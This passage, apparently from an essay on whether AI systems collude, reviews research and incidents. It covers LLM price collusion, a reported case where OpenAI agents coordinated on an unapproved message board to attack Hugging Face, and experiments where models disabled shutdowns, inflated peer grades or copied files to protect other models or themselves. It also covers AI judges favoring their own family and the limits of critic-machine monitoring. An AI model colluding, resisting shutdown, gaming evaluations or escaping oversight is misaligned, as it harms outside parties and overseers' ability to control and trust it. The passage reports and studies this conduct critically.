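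A calculation shows why he wants many systems of different kinds. Suppose each system has a 10 percent chance of exposing a plot. If the chances are independent, a plot stays secret 81 percent of the time with two systems and only 12 percent of the time with twenty. But if the twenty are copies of one model that all make the same choice, the plot stays secret 90 percent of the time, however many copies there are.

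The usual objection to Drexler is that twenty machines much cleverer than their makers would all see that they do better by cooperating, whatever traps people had set for them. This may be right for some groups, but he needs only one arrangement that people can build, that does useful work, and whose machines would betray each other. The objection is stronger when the prize is very large. A critic that exposes a plot for a small reward might be giving up a share of the whole world, and it would have to trust people to keep their promise.

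His argument also covers a narrower kind of machine than Colossus, mainly systems that answer questions while people make the choices. Colossus proposes a plan, chooses it, carries it out, checks the result and remembers everything.

### Pricing programs

The oldest experimental evidence comes from economics. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three colleagues had simple learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a method that tries different actions and gradually chooses more often those that have brought high rewards. Nobody told the programs to collude and they could not exchange messages, yet they learned to keep prices above the competitive level. When one program cut its price, the other cut its own for several rounds and then gradually raised it again.

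Rival programs can act together without any sympathy between them. Suppose two firms each earn 10 a week at a high price. A firm that undercuts the other earns 16 for one week, after which both charge low prices and earn 5 a week each. Undercutting gains the firm 6 once and loses it 5 in every later week. It therefore pays only if the firm thinks that, in each week, the chance of the market lasting another week is below about 55 percent.

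Q-learning programs need a long and expensive period of practice, so some economists doubted that firms would ever use them to set prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using language models, which need no such practice. A separate model set prices for each of two firms. After every round, each model received both prices and the demand for its own product. Its instructions were to maximize long-term profit, and they included no mention of collusion, retaliation, price wars or the fact that the competitor was also a machine.

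The models quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level, but small changes in the wording of their instructions had a large effect. When the instructions repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, the two firms earned nearly as much as a monopolist would have. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, with instructions mentioning that a lower price might sell more. To find out why, Fish and colleagues stopped some runs partway through and replaced the model's written reasoning with a passage from another run that advised avoiding a price war. Prices then rose substantially, so reasoning about avoiding a price war was at least part of the cause.

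The result also held in the 2026 version of the study, with the newer GPT-5.2 and when the two firms used different kinds of pricing program. The programs therefore did not have to be copies of each other, which is relevant to Guardian. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) similarly found that when firms chose how much of several products to make, the models divided the products between them.

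But the pricing models did what their owners had asked and made them money. The closest parallel in Jones's plot would be two defense computers that obey their own governments and avoid provoking each other, which both governments would welcome.

### The message board

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The agents being tested began communicating through an unapproved message board, and over several days they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of the evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR (2026) describes the attack as coordinated. According to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, the investigators reviewed more than 70,000 messages and files and found that about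 1,200 agents had used the board and 700 had joined the attack.

OpenAI had told the agents to solve the tests. The board and the attack were the agents' own doing, which OpenAI calls an unintended by-product of trying to solve the tests. This is much closer to Colossus than a price cartel is, because the agents worked together in a way their developer did not want and harmed an outside company.

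However, these agents all ran on models from one developer, OpenAI, rather than from rivals, and they all had the same kind of task. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity, and Redwood Research estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5 percent. Some agents seem to have given up part of their own chance of success to help the group, which could mean that they valued the group's success for its own sake. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, point out that the public evidence can't distinguish this from simpler explanations. Near copies may find it easy to guess what the others will do, or may treat another copy's success as their own.

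### Whether models protect other models

Computer scientists at Berkeley and Santa Cruz have tested whether a model will protect another model from being shut down, behavior that looks more like loyalty. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, they gave a model an office task at a fictional AI company, such as grading another model's work or managing its files. If it did the task faithfully, the company would shut the other model down. The instructions never asked it to prevent this. Documents only showed it that the other model existed and how their past interactions had gone.

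All eight models tested, from six American and Chinese developers, sometimes protected another model by inflating its grades, disabling its shutdown or copying its files to another machine. The journalist Jeremy Kahn reports some of the rates in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7 percent of trials when it had worked well with the other model before. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 usually objected openly and refused the task. Models protected even uncooperative partners, though less often. The presence of another model also made them protect themselves more. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31 percent of trials when it had information about a peer and 1 percent when it did not.

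These models overrode their users' instructions for another machine's benefit, which the pricing programs never did. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that her team does not know why. The models may have been playing a role, copying stories in their training data or applying too widely a general rule against causing harm. Her team had not yet tested whether a model would do the same to save a human employee from being fired. If it would, the results show a reluctance to get anybody removed rather than a tendency to side with machines against people. Kahn's article does not say whether any model protected one built by a competing company.

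Perrault and Wilder varied how closely the two models were related. They described an imaginary platform on which each model earns credits, pays 10 a round to keep running, and shuts down for good if its balance falls below zero. In one round, a model with 9 credits could take a task worth 1 credit and survive, or take nothing so that another model would earn 100. The other model never took part. The researchers only described it, for example as the first model's own continuation, as a "fork" with the same memory, or as a different model with similar goals.

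GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 behaved in similar ways, and only Claude Fable 5.1 stood out:

| Model | How much it valued the other's credits | Whether it would shut down to benefit the other |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | As much as its own for a continuation, a fork or a model with similar goals, and less otherwise | Often for its continuation, almost never for anyone else |
| GLM 5.3, from China's Z.ai | More for models closer to itself | Broadly similar to GPT-5.6 Sol |
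| Claude Fable 5.1 | As much as its own for nearly every model | Usually, even for an unrelated model |

Colossus and Guardian differ in design and history but appear to share a goal, so they best fit the description of a different model with similar goals. GPT-5.6 Sol treated such a model as a close ally and counted its gains as much as its own, but would not give up its own existence for the other model. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol that they would repeat the test many times and score its average earnings, it became much more selfish, though it still gave the other model some weight.

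These figures deserve little weight. GPT-5.6 Sol treated a "fork" very differently from a "continuation" when its own survival was at stake, although the two descriptions were otherwise identical. Perrault and Wilder warn that results from one setting may not carry over to another. Also, nobody outside the imaginary platform stood to lose anything, so a model could be generous without betraying a person.

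Similar machines don't necessarily cooperate. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) put copies of one model in a group, with no manager and no way to talk, and let each decide how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Claude cooperated every time, DeepSeek 64 percent of the time and Qwen never. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models from seven developers through 38 standard games and found cooperation rates from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The developer was the best predictor of a model's rate, but rates also changed between generations from the same developer. OpenAI's fell from about 50 percent to 1.5 percent in four generations, while Google's rose from 8 to 57 percent. An upgrade to one country's machine might therefore end its cooperation with another's.

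And in Payne's nuclear games, where each model led a rival state, the models from different companies attacked each other readily.

### Whether they favor other models' work

A government might ask one AI system to check another, so it also matters whether models judge each other fairly. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude models gave higher scores to answers from their own family (models from the same developer) after allowing for quality, but Llama and Mistral models did not. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) compared how judges from different families scored the same candidate and found that every family tested favored its own.

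Much of this preference seems to come from familiarity. On average, each piece of a word was about twice as predictable to a judge in text from its own family as in text from other families. When the researchers adjusted for this, the preference shrank by 61 percent. This kind of bias would make Colossus favor American machines over Guardian, the opposite of what happens in the film.

Other results hold across companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), nine models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, regardless of who had built them. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), models chose between products, and between academic papers, described either by a person or by a language model, and mostly preferred the language model's description. But Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic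 Agents and Human Experts*, found that how far models said they trusted people and algorithms conflicted with which of the two they relied on. A preference for machine-written descriptions is a poor guide to which side a model would take in a dispute.

### The conditions in the film and outside it

Drexler's conditions make it possible to compare the film with two of the real cases.

| What makes joint action easier | Colossus and Guardian | Pricing models | OpenAI's agents |
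|---|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Two | Two | About 1,200 |
| The scheme survives a defection | No | No | Yes, agents came and went |
| Similar participants | Different designs, compatible goals | Usually the same model, sometimes different programs | Largely copies |
| Free communication | A fast open line | Only the prices themselves | A shared message board |
| Repeated moves that the others can see | Yes | Yes | Yes, through messages and files |
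| Everyone knows the conditions hold | Probably | No | Partly |

No single condition seems essential for coordination, except perhaps repeated, visible moves. The pricing models coordinated without talking, and OpenAI's agents did so in a group of more than a thousand. In all three cases the participants could also gain from the same outcome, and none had the job of exposing the others.

The film gives its machines nearly every advantage, and their alliance has one weakness, which is that either machine could defect. If Guardian had shot down the missile heading for Siberia, the Soviet government could have held out, and Colossus would have lost half of its threat. A third machine assigned only to watch the other two might have encouraged such a split. It could hardly have stopped the alliance by raising the alarm, though, because the governments were already worried enough to cut the line.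 They had no way to act on a warning once both machines had missiles. For the same reason, the critic machines Drexler proposes are useful only while people still make the decisions.

Rival armies today have no open line between their systems, and those systems have many separate tasks, as Drexler would want. But the armies could be at greater risk than Jones's superpowers because their systems could be more alike. Colossus and Guardian came from two secret programs that shared nothing, whereas two modern armies could build their planning software on the same freely downloadable model. Their systems would then be near copies with opposite orders. None of these experiments has tested such copies in a situation where the machines' cooperation would harm people on both sides. A simulation could do this fairly easily, with a human ally replacing the second machine in half of the runs to show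 whether the models treat the two differently.
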